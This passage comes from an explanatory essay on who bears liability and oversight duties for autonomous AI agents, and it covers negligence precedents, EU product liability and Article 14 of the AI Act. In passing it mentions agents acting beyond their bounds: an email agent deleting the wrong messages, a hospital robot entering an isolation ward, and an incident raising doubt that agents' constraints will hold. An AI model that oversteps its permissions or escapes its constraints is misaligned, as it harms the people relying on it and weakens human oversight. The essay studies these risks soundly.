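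The reply leaves part of Matthias's problem unsolved. It shows why someone is answerable for taking a risk, but not how to divide the blame when one firm trained the model, another built the agent and a hospital chose which doors it could open. If all of them took every known precaution, it may be unfair to blame any of them for the accident. The patient still needs compensation, which the law can provide without blaming anyone.

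### Foreseeability in negligence law

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a foreseeable kind. The owner of an opaque system might argue that nobody foresaw what it did. Two well-known decisions by British judges show how far an owner can rely on that defence.

In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), a ship's crew spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire and damaged a wharf. The shipping company was not liable for the fire, because on the evidence it could not reasonably have known that oil floating on water would burn. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns from a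 paraffin lamp were foreseeable, which was enough to establish liability.

Opacity usually makes it hard to predict how an accident will happen, but the kind of accident is still fairly obvious. A hospital can foresee that a robot which chooses its own routes will at some point go where it shouldn't, even if it can't foresee that the robot will mistake a cleaner's yellow sign for a closed corridor and turn into the isolation ward. Each published failure also makes the next one easier to foresee. After Yue's experience, a company that lets an agent delete emails will struggle to argue that it didn't know the agent might delete the wrong ones.

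The other elements of negligence are harder to prove. In another passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, the UN brief warns of difficult questions about causation and reasonable care, and about losses too large for one firm to cover. If no one can tell why the robot entered the ward, the patient may be unable to show that better testing would have prevented it. It is also hard to say how much testing is reasonable when the failure rate could still be 0.1% after 3,000 runs without a failure.

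Product liability avoids some of this, because the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This shifts part of the financial risk of opaque systems to manufacturers, who are best placed to make them less opaque.

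### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Negligence and product liability apply after someone has suffered harm. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

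Article 14's duty to enable correct interpretation takes into account which interpretation tools are available, so it seems to require companies to make good use of existing tools, not to solve the whole problem of opacity. A stricter duty looks impossible to meet for an opaque system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says that it is often not possible to find out why an AI system made a decision, and gives this as one reason for having the law.

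Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. A company could put a warning on every screen and still have reviewers who approve most of the dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. Since the article requires effective oversight, a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors, such as the results of tests that mix a few harmless fake errors into their work.

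Companies don't have to comply yet. The AI Act was generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. The dates below come from the October 2026 version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

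| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Working in a hospital doesn't by itself make a delivery robot high-risk, but the robot could be high-risk if, for example, its AI were a safety component of a product that Annex I covers. An agent that tidies an inbox would normally fall outside both groups, so Article 14 would not have required a stop button for Yue's agent.

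The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research reports that a standard on quality management came out in October 2026 and that the other standards are still in preparation. Until those are ready, companies have no agreed description of what effective oversight involves in practice.

### How much autonomy to allow

Mitchell and colleagues would ban agents that write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed products and research to see how autonomy affects fourteen values, and concluded that risks to safety, security and privacy grow as people give up control. They found mixed effects on efficiency and helpfulness, and no clear benefit that only full autonomy provides. On security, they argue that as long as developers determine what code an agent can run, they can block dangerous connections in advance, but an agent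 that writes its own code may open a breach that nobody foresaw.

The history of nuclear false alarms supports keeping people in charge when a mistake would be catastrophic. In 1980, computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. Officers discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example gives less support to having people approve routine requests, because the officers had independent evidence to compare, unlike someone approving the fiftieth request of the afternoon.

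Mitchell and colleagues report that supporters of full autonomy hope it would help us understand human intelligence or make up for human error. Some supporters also expect artificial general intelligence, which they think would be fully autonomous, to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system. Their review sorts possible benefits and harms without measuring how often either occurs, so it can't show how much risk each step up in autonomy adds.

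The main alternative to a ban is to match autonomy to risk, as in the ExxonMobil review procedure, which lets a system advise engineers but not install equipment. Article 14 similarly requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters and doesn't require approval of every action, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One reason for this approach is that people who have to approve harmless steps all day are less likely to notice a harmful one.

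Matching autonomy to risk requires estimating the risk, which opacity and open environments make difficult. A hospital that relies on a clean test record may be badly wrong about the resin or the yellow sign. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent can combine steps that each look safe into something harmful, so rating actions one by one will miss some dangers. It is safer to base an agent's autonomy on the worst its permissions would allow than on its past behavior. By that standard, a robot that can open only six harmless doors can choose its own route among them, while one with a master key would need much closer supervision even after a year without an incident.

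On this appro, the two sides disagree less than the word "ban" suggests. A programming agent that writes code inside a sandbox still works within predefined constraints, so Mitchell and colleagues' ban might not cover it. The two sides still dispute whether any task justifies removing the constraints, and whether the constraints will hold as agents become more capable, which nobody can assume after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

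The UN brief offers options rather than recommendations on how much autonomy to allow, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Shared reporting would help. A hospital that makes fifty deliveries a day needs two months to reach 3,000, while five hundred such hospitals would reach that number in about three hours. If staff report the failures, the combined record would also include far more wet floors and misplaced signs than any one hospital could think to test.
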